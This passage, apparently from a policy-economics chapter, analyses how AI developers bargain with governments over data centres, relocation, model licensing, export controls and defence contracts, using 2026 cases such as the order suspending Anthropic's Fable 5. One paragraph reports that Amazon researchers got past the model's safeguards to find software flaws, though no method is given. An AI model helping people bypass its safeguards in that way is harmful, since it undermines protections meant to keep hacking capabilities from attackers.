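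The chapter gives examples of governments granting incentives, but none of a government withdrawing them from a finished data centre. Finding evidence of hold-up would require comparing the terms at signing with the terms some years after construction, in American states as well as developing countries. A new charge aimed at existing data centres would be evidence, especially if the same government still offered low rates to new ones, but an increase that applied to every business or that the contract had scheduled would not. Rich countries with independent courts belong in the comparison too, because they also change terms after companies have invested. Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

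Governments can also be the side with the sunk investment. The World Bank notes that a commercial developer blocked in one country can build in another, while a government that has staked its reputation on a national data centre bears the public anger and the cost if the project stalls. A town that has paid for new power lines to serve one customer is in a similar position.

### How far the comparison with oil goes

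*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's "sovereign AI" projects, in which companies sell governments national computing and models, with the arrangements British and American oil companies had in the twentieth-century Middle East. Those companies obtained exclusive rights over large territories. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which helped it steer disputes over profits towards technical questions. New types of contract in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal control, but many could not use that control because they could not examine the companies' activities well enough.

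That last problem also applies readily to AI. A ministry may own the building and the chips but still depend on a foreign company for the model, the updates and the trained staff.

The hold-up part of the comparison is weaker. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas developers can put a data centre in any country with enough electricity and permission to import chips. A government that seized an oil field also gained a product the world would keep buying. A government that seizes a data centre gets chips that newer ones will soon outperform and, at most, a copy of the model running on them. The developer still has a copy and can serve its customers from another country. If it fears seizure, it can keep its best models out of the country, which is one way of transferring fewer capabilities.

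Chips are also easier to move than an oil well. In the example, if the company could recover 20 elsewhere instead of 10, an even split after construction would leave it with exactly the 60 it spent. If it could recover more than 20, it would build even if it expected the government to break its promise. A host government can reduce the amount the company could recover by refusing to let the chips leave the country.

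Chips age quickly, so the company has to decide every few years whether to replace the ones in its data centre. This makes the relationship look more like the repeated deal than the one-off one, because the host government has a new reason to treat the company fairly each time a replacement is due. But ageing hurts the company during a dispute. If a data centre full of new chips closes for a year, the chips lose a good part of their useful life, whereas a copper deposit loses nothing when its mine closes for the same time.

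### Whether a developer could leave the United States

The discussion so far has assumed a foreign company bargaining with a host government. But the leading developers' most important negotiations are with their home governments, where leaving would mean moving the whole company. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the executive branch could stop such a move and very likely would.

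To escape American control completely, a developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and models abroad. Sending the chips abroad counts as an export under the Export Administration Regulations even without a sale, and the president can tighten those rules by executive order. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Congress does not have to approve either step, and people who defy the restrictions can go to prison.

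A secret departure is not realistic. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, and a frontier developer would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Abandoning its American assets and starting again abroad would also be hard, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could press chipmakers not to sell to the developer by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to refuse the developer as a customer. Redwood Research concludes that a developer that left would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

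If so, moving abroad is a poor outside option, and threatening to do it should not get a developer better terms. The government's counter-threat to block the move is also unusually credible, because blocking it would keep the developer's models, jobs and tax revenue in the country.

One objection is that American export controls have leaked badly. Chinese customers have leased, copied or smuggled restricted chips in large quantities, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, and the Trump administration has allowed some sales to China. Redwood Research replies that chip sales abroad earn money for American companies and that a president can stop them later, while a departed developer brings in much less and would be hard to get back. The reply seems right about motives. The leaks show weak enforcement against many small shipments, but they are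 weak evidence of whether officials would notice OpenAI leaving.

The legal position is less certain. It is unclear whether existing rules forbid sending every model's weights abroad, and a court ruling against Trump's tariffs has already limited the emergency powers. Redwood Research argues that the tariff case is different because tariffs are taxes, not outright bans. The question about weights has mattered less since the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which showed that the executive can restrict foreigners' access to particular models at short notice.

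A company could also move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres. That would be much easier, but the American government would still have the power the company was trying to escape, which is the power to cut off its computing. Researchers can resign and join a foreign rival, but they cannot take the chips with them. Few places have enough capital and electricity for a frontier developer and enough independence to resist American pressure.

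A stronger objection to Redwood Research's position is that chips age, so within a few years the location of today's data centres will matter less than the location of the next ones. Yew and colleagues report that OpenAI is already developing computing sites in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Redwood Research expects a backlash against even a gradual departure, but officials would struggle to tell when ordinary foreign expansion had become a departure. A developer that cannot leave can still threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere. It can also threaten to move from one American state to another, since export controls do not apply within the country.

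Redwood Research says that developers have already tried to fend off regulation by threatening to relocate, but it names no case, so it is unclear from its account whether the threats worked. Oil companies fought Canada's National Energy Program by moving drilling rigs out of the country, cancelling new investments and persuading the US government to take their side. Eden and colleagues report that the companies defeated the programme. An American developer threatening to leave the United States would have neither the movable equipment nor the backing of a powerful home government that the oil companies had.

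### China and the sale of Manus

China has tried to stop an AI company from leaving. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip or analysing a market. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022. After a funding round led by the American investor Benchmark, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and later cut most of its staff in China. In December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

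Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January. In March they barred two of the startup's founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On April 27 the country's main planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. Meta had already completed the deal and put the technology into some of its products. It said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

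The parties undid the deal, although a person familiar with the agency's thinking had told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to undo and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump. Tencent, ZhenFund and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), and on September 1 it became an independent company again under its founders. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* called the reversal of a completed AI deal unprecedented. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reported that Manus was soon hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market.

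The price helps to explain why Meta gave way. It got back about what it had paid, so by complying it lost a product and several months of work, but not $2 billion. It could easily have lost more by fighting Beijing. The founders had much less choice. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, but two of its founders were in China, where the government could keep them, so the move had improved their outside option less than it seemed to.

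The Manus case is evidence that a government facing a technological rival may accept diplomatic damage to keep an AI company. We can learn little about American law from it. China controlled people's movements, while Redwood Research's argument about the United States relies mainly on control over chips and money. Manus was also far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Chinese government did not depend on it for anything comparable to the Pentagon's use of Claude.

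Beijing then made it harder for other companies to leave. Less than two months after blocking the sale, it announced new rules on outbound investment, as Lim and Loo (2026) reported in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*. AI companies now need permission before raising Western money, and the government has banned exports of frontier models and source code. It had already restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some of their spouses and children now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

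Founders have reacted much like the data-centre company when it expects a higher tax. Some prominent firms moved their holding companies from places such as the Cayman Islands to mainland China, presumably to please the authorities. But Hindustan Times also describes entrepreneurs arriving in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese grants and subsidies so that they can build abroad from the start. Others set up companies with a mix of Chinese and foreign founders. The Business Times expects engineers with global ambitions to face the choice earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for the government to stop them.

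## Licensing and government control over release

Developers release new models every few months. If each release needs the government's consent, the government has repeated chances to withhold it, whereas a data centre needs its main permits only once. Licensing therefore matters most to a developer that cannot realistically leave the country.

Licensing was popular in Washington well before any official tried it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. Congress enacted neither proposal. President Biden instead obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including a promise to test their models for dangers before release.

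A licence can keep dangerous models off the market, but it also shields established developers from newcomers and lets the government impose delay.

### Screening out dangerous models

Suppose one new model in five is dangerous. Releasing a safe model benefits the public by 10 units, and releasing a dangerous one harms it by 100. A regulator that knew nothing else would refuse every model, because the average release would harm the public by 12 units. It should approve a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below one in 11.

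A developer usually knows more than the government about whether its model is safe, but it would call the model safe whether or not it was. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting modelled what a regulator can learn from a company's decision to submit a product. In a simplified version, approval is worth 50 to the developer, and the government's tests pass every safe model but catch 80% of dangerous ones. A developer with a dangerous model has a 20% chance of approval, so applying is worth 10 to it on average. If an application costs 20 in staff time and delay, only developers with safe models apply.

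This works only if the tests are good. If they caught only half of the dangerous models, bluffing would be worth 25, and the cost of 20 would no longer deter it. If every developer then applied, one in nine of the models that passed would be dangerous, which is too many for the regulator to approve any of them.

Often the developer doesn't know whether its model is dangerous either. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) studies a company and a regulator that learn from the same research, which the company pays for. The company has no reason to continue once the evidence is just good enough for approval. In the example, it would stop when the chance of danger fell to one in 11, and approved models would be worth nothing to the public on average. If the regulator could commit in advance to a limit of one in 50, the company would test for longer, and the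 average approved model would be worth 7.8 to the public. A much stricter limit might discourage the company from starting the research at all.

A regulator therefore gains from setting a standard beforehand and keeping to it. That takes some discipline, because once a model has reached one in 12, approving it looks better than sending it back.

### Shelter from new competitors

A developer that expects to earn 50 can afford a license application that costs 20. A newcomer that expects to earn 15 will stay out of the market even if its model is perfectly safe, and the established developers will keep the customers it would have taken.

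A strict licence can give the government more control over releases but also weaken its bargaining position as a buyer. The government is a customer of these companies, and each comparable supplier improves its outside option, so it loses leverage if licensing leaves fewer of them. The size of this effect depends on who needs the licence. If small developers and makers of open-weight models are exempt, the burden falls mainly on the leading companies.

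### What delay costs

Since GPT-4, no model has led for much more than three months. Suppose a new model earns the same amount each day for the 90 days before a rival matches it. Delaying its release for a two-week review would cost the developer about 16% of those earnings. A 30-day review would cost a third, and a 90-day review would cost all of them.

In the spring of 2026, officials and companies bargained over how long the government could have access to a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft order from May would have given the government up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. President Trump rejected the draft and signed a version with 30 days.

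The example overstates the developer's loss if every rival has to wait as long, or if the review runs alongside tests the developer would do anyway. But Chinese developers don't have to wait for a U.S. review. During the American interventions of June and July, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

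Delay also affects the terms of other deals, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model. A ministry reviewing a finished AI model usually loses less from waiting than the company that has already paid to train it.

### Voluntary agreements under threat

A government can get much of what licensing would give it by threatening to pass a law, without actually passing one. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, a 1998 paper on pollution by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, models how this works. A regulator offers a company terms, and if the company refuses, the legislature imposes a mandatory rule with probability p. If the rule would cost the company M, refusing costs pM on average, so the company accepts any terms that cost no more than pM. With p at 0.4 and M at 100, it accepts terms costing up to 40. This is a voluntary agreement under threat, which a company has no legal duty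 to accept but accepts because it expects worse if it refuses.

The government also has a limit, which is the protection it can expect without an agreement. Suppose a mandatory rule would provide 100 units of protection at a cost to the company of 100, and the company could provide the same protection for 80 if it chose the method itself. Without an agreement, the government has a 40% chance of imposing the rule, so it can expect 40 units of protection on average, and the company can expect a cost of 40. The company could provide those 40 units voluntarily for 32. The two can therefore settle on any terms that cost the company between 32 and 40, and bargaining power determines where in that range they settle. Even at the top of the range, the public gets 50 units of protection, half of what the law would provide, but it is certain to get them.

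If p falls to 0.1, the most the company will accept drops to 10. A company that had already signed terms costing 36 would then be better off breaking them, unless a contract or concern for its reputation held it back. Signing may also lower p. If a well-publicised pledge cuts the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.1, a company will accept terms costing up to 30, even if the pledge protects the public much less than one would expect from so large a fall in p.

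The government has more trouble getting voluntary terms accepted when many companies must agree. Suppose there are six companies, and the terms would cost each of them 30 while a law would cost each of them 100. If a single refusal is enough to make the government seek the law, and the law has a 0.4 chance of passing, refusing has an expected cost of 40, so all six sign. But if each refusal raises the chance of a law by only a sixth of that, or about 0.07, refusing adds less than 7 to a company's expected cost and saves it 30. All six then refuse and face an expected cost of 40 each, although each would rather have paid 30. In general, a company accepts terms costing up to M, the cost of the law, times the amount by which its own refusal raises p, the chance of the law. A government can avoid this problem by threatening each company separately.

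All of this assumes that companies dislike the law. A developer that already spends heavily on safety may want a rule that makes its rivals spend as much, in which case it would not fear a law.

### The June executive order

The government was already testing models by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI had given it access to their models before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes. The Commerce Department signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking had alarmed officials.

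Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public release. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

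This was formally a request with no penalty attached, though that changed ten days later. Under the Segerson–Miceli model, developers would agree to a request without a penalty only if the terms burdened them little.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations defending their own software. On June 12, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from accessing either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

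Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A senior White House official told Politico that the government used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

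A report by Amazon researchers triggered the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The researchers had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

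On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised the government: earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard.

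This is the clearest example so far of a penalty in force during talks. A bargaining model predicts that such a penalty will move the terms considerably against Anthropic, since it was losing sales every day during the negotiations. The new classifier and the promised resources are consistent with that prediction. But Anthropic describes the commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, and it had its own reasons to want a common standard, so it probably conceded less than the list of commitments suggests.

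The order looks like a poor way to screen models. Anthropic says every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar argument. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, officials stopped one model over something that models still on sale could do. But Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government has not published its evidence.

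The order also had a drawback for the United States. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Foreign customers that have seen Washington cut off access have more reason to pay for a fallback, and each customer with a fallback makes the next threat to cut off access less effective.

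### GPT-5.6 and the cost of refusing

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still switched off. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it first released the model only to government-approved organisations, around 20 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a wider release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

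No order compelled OpenAI, so its case is a better example of a voluntary agreement under threat than Anthropic's. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts 19 days for Anthropic's shutdown and two weeks for OpenAI's restricted release, and infers that developers expected resistance to cost more than compliance. If a day of restricted release cost as much as a day of shutdown, accepting 14 days to avoid a possible 19 made sense only if OpenAI thought the chance of an order was above 74%. But a shutdown also cuts off customers who have begun to rely on the AI model, so a restricted day may have cost less. If it cost half as much, a 37% chance was enough. OpenAI also had to decide before anyone had announced when Anthropic's shutdown would end, which made refusing look even riskier.

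Altman's remark that OpenAI had been planning an open launch supports the explanation, because it suggests that the company would not have delayed on its own. The remark does not show that fear of an export order was decisive, since OpenAI may also have wanted official goodwill for other reasons, including its contracts.

The threat worked on OpenAI partly because the government could direct it at a single company. A company that refused would face the consequences alone and could not rely on a rival's refusal to protect it.

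### The unpublished framework

The administration presented its finished voluntary framework to the leading companies on August 4. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not intend to publish it. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. The 30-day review includes high-security storage for the model, limits on employees' access to it and detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

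The framework exempts open models and probably won't cover developers with less advanced systems, so it is less of a barrier to newcomers than an ordinary licence. Yet *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy. They could not read the rules that would apply to them if their models improved, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia had been present at the discussions. A small developer has to plan its next model without knowing whether the release will be delayed by a month.

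Exempting open models also leaves a gap in the screening. A developer cannot recall published weights, so a mistaken release is permanent, whereas Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 in an evening. The exemption makes more sense as a way to avoid putting American open models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, whose release an American review cannot stop.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord at the White House. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it created no new regulatory requirements.

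That same day Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By ruling out a law on the day he asked for voluntary terms, he set p close to zero, and the model predicts that such terms will place almost no burden on companies. The accord fits that prediction well. AI Central's critical blog post *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and argues that every signatory already had similar controls.

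A model in which developers concede as little as the threat requires cannot explain why several of them spent September asking for stricter rules than those they signed. Anthropic's Amodei had called for the leading companies to slow down, and Musk and Altman wanted time for safety measures to catch up. The number of signatories may partly explain why the text was weaker. A text that everyone must sign can be no stricter than its most reluctant signatory will accept, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down the danger.

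AI Central gives a less flattering explanation. The accord leaves room for its measures to become law later, and the companies that wrote them would comply from the first day, while smaller rivals would have to spend money to catch up. The model predicts that developers will accept stricter voluntary terms as the threat of legislation grows. The Democrats' gains in November's elections probably made a federal law more likely, so the next test is whether developers now accept stricter terms than they did in September.

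### Anthropic's draft bill and the NSA's request

Anthropic had asked for a statute on the day of the June order. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

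A developer can consistently want a law and draft a mild one. Before June, developers could release models fairly freely without a law, but afterwards they risked another letter. The government's use of its discretion therefore made legislation more attractive to the company it acted against. Suppose the risk of another letter costs a developer 40 a year on average, a mild law with a court hearing would cost it 25, and a stricter law would cost it 60. The developer will lobby for the mild law and against the strict one.

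In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government first. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of December 5. They said they were withholding their methods, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

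The NSA has made similar requests before. In the late 1970s its director, Bobby Inman, warned that academic cryptographers might face legal restrictions, and in 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for review. That was close to a textbook case of agreement under threat. The 2026 case is harder to interpret because no penalty for refusing is publicly known. The companies gave the agency part of what it reportedly wanted, but they also had their own reason for secrecy, since their products depend on the internet too. A pause by two companies also gains less time if others can make the same discoveries, and two independent findings suggest they can.

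The request applied to an earlier stage of development than the June orders did. A government that controls research, rather than just the release of finished models, can prevent the knowledge from being developed. But it then also loses the chance to learn about a weakness from a friendly company.

### A visible price for consent

To get consent to release a model, developers give the government access and staff time and accept delays, all of which are hard to value. Chipmakers, by contrast, have paid money for permission to export. In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences, and that he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. The share was 25% for the more powerful H200 chip, which he approved in December.

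If Nvidia made a profit of 60 on every 100 of sales that need a licence, and nothing on them without one, it would pay up to 60 for consent. A charge of 15 or 25 would leave it most of the gain. The government should refuse unless the payment and any other benefits outweigh the harm to national security. By that test, officials who accepted 25 on each 100 of H200 sales must have valued the damage at less than 25 or seen another benefit, such as keeping Chinese developers reliant on American chips. The higher charge for the better chip could reflect greater danger, greater profit or a tougher negotiation.

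Charging for a licence can undermine screening, because a government that earns money from approvals has a reason to approve. A chip is also just as useful to a foreign army after the seller has paid a quarter of the revenue to the US Treasury. The legal basis for charging is doubtful too, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for licence applications. But the companies that pay gain from the deal, so they have little reason to sue.

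### Is this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It attributes this system to a series of events rather than a single step, and says the order against Anthropic showed every other developer what could happen if they refused. Lutnick's own words support the argument. When Fable 5 returned, he said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June executive order an involuntary approval regime in practice, as its author had already done when Trump signed the order.

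The government denies that it is licensing frontier AI. The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials describe the framework as voluntary and the export controls as an emergency measure against one company that would not cooperate. Trump has repeatedly promised not to hold the industry back.

The denial is weak for Anthropic in June, since the letter imposed a licence requirement on two named models. OpenAI's case also counts as licensing if the word includes informal consent, although OpenAI could in principle have refused. Events since August are harder to judge. If a developer declined the review, released a top model and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence for the government's account. A second order following a refusal would be evidence against it. Because the framework is secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether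 a developer refused review or its model never qualified. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

### What the law allows

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it privately tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use them. Such letters are routine for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

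Users of Fable 5 send questions and get answers, but they never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is doubtful that this counts as an export. Sharing something with a foreigner inside the United States counts only if it "releases" technology or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the rules already exempt showing finished software to a foreigner in the country, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

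The cited military-intelligence rule also applies only to a short list of countries, so it does not obviously justify a ban on Canadians. A customer made some of these arguments in a lawsuit filed on June 23. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked on what basis the department had bypassed the public notice the statute requires. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose a general licence without support in a statute.

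Free speech law also limits government control over release, because American courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections. In film censorship cases, these protections have included a prompt decision, quick access to a judge and a burden of proof on the censor.

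A doubtful legal basis should weaken a threat most when courts act quickly. If a developer expects courts to strike down half of such orders immediately, a threat that would have extracted terms costing 40 extracts terms costing only 20. But a lawsuit can easily outlast the three months in which a model leads the field, so a developer may win the case after losing most of what it was fighting for. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours and got its models back by negotiation. Without a fast injunction, the law restrains this power mainly by making officials worry about later cases.

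### Unwritten conditions

The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but it objects to secret, unlimited discretion. Hypothetically, officials could name one political party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other. They could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor the president's family had invested in, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk, so outsiders could not tell whether the June order was about safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes that complaint and calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The James Madison Institute, a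 free-market think tank, expects any such choke point to become a political tool, even if its designers mean well.

Bargaining theory supports the worry without assuming that officials are corrupt. Training costs are sunk by the time a model is ready, so control over release invites hold-up, as control over a finished data centre does. In the earlier example, a finished model earns 1 a day for 90 days. If the government can withhold consent indefinitely, the developer would give up almost 90 to get it, and officials can ask for things unrelated to safety. A binding 30-day limit caps the demand at 30. Written criteria reduce it further, since a developer that plainly meets them can expect to win quickly. The June order mentions 30 days but states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

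The government has good reason to keep its tests secret, since publishing them could show attackers what the models can do, and developers might train their models to pass. De Mooy answers that export rules have long combined secret methods with public thresholds. Encryption rules, for instance, specified the key length at which a product needed review, so a company could work out its obligations without seeing any classified analysis. A comparable rule for AI would name the hacking abilities that trigger a review and set a deadline for the decision. Officials would lose some leverage over developers, but they would find it easier to refuse a well-connected company whose model had failed.

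## The government as customer

A government that only buys models has less power over a developer than a licensing authority does, because it can only buy from someone else, while a licensing authority can stop the developer from selling a model to anyone. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the biggest so far between an AI developer and a customer, began over one contract clause. The two sides negotiated for months before the Pentagon threatened to use powers that no ordinary customer has.

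### What a large buyer can demand

Suppose a ministry likes two developers' models equally, and either developer could serve it at a cost of 60. If switching is free, the developers will undercut each other until the price is close to 60, and a third supplier would hardly change that price. But if the ministry has built its software around one model and switching would cost it 15, its current supplier can charge up to 75. The ministry can reduce its switching cost by keeping a second model running in some of its offices, though it then has to maintain both.

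A new supplier also needs security approval for secret work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out most of the undisputed facts in the case.

A buyer also has more power if the developer depends on it for revenue. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recounts that the company raised $30 billion from investors in a single round in February 2026. Losing only the contract would have done Anthropic little harm, especially if it could sell the same computing power to other customers.

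A buyer of that size can expect a discount, a custom version or extra security, as long as these cost the developer less than it earns from the contract. To get a concession that costs more than the contract is worth, the buyer has to pay extra or threaten the developer with something worse than losing the contract.

Governments can make such threats. Judge Rita Lin, who decided Anthropic's case in California, distinguished a government's "contractual power", such as ending a contract, from its sovereign power. An ordinary customer can stop buying from a company but cannot order the company's other customers to stop. The Pentagon can come close to this, because many companies would rather drop one software supplier than lose their military work.

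### Who decides what a contract leaves out

No contract can list everything a ministry might do with a general-purpose model. In the 1980s and 1990s, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership around this problem. The right to decide whatever a contract doesn't cover is called residual control, and it normally belongs to the owner of the asset. For example, a company that rents a machine may use it as the contract allows, and the owner decides everything else.

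Residual control affects who is willing to invest. Suppose a ministry could spend 20 adapting its systems to a model, which would make the contract worth 30 more. If the developer can wait until the ministry needs something the contract doesn't cover, and then demand half the gain, the ministry gets back only 15 and won't spend the 20. If the ministry has control, it keeps the whole 30. But a developer that expects the ministry to make such demands has the same reason not to build a special government version. Under the theory, control should go to the side whose investment adds more.

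A clause that allows "any lawful use" gives residual control to the government. A developer that bans certain uses keeps part of that control. Even a short list of bans raises the question of who decides whether a new use falls under it.

Suppose a new use is worth 20 to the ministry, but the developer would value avoiding it at 50 because of lost customers, departing staff and its owners' moral objections. If the developer has the right to refuse, the ministry would offer at most 20, which isn't enough to change the developer's mind. If the ministry has the right to go ahead, the developer would pay up to 50 to prevent the use, and the ministry would accept anything above 20. The use doesn't happen in either case, so control affects only whether the developer has to pay the ministry.

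That reasoning holds only if the developer knows about the use. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts to Claude, so it could not have bargained over each use as it arose. The two sides had to settle in advance who would decide.

A model running on a classified network also splits control in a way that a rented machine doesn't. The Pentagon or its contractor holds the copy, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. But Anthropic trains the next version, and training determines how the model responds to requests nobody foresaw. Grogan argues that a government gains the most control by holding open weights, because the supplier then cannot withdraw the model. But the best open models still trail the best closed ones by months.

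### What the model predicts about the limits

In the earlier worked example, a contract was worth 100 to the two sides together. The ministry could get 40 elsewhere and the developer 30, and they split the value 55–45. Suppose this contract limits how the ministry may use the model, and that removing the limits would raise the contract's value to the ministry by 20 and lower its value to the developer by 50. The contract would then be worth only 70, which the two could get without a deal, so the limits should stay in the contract.

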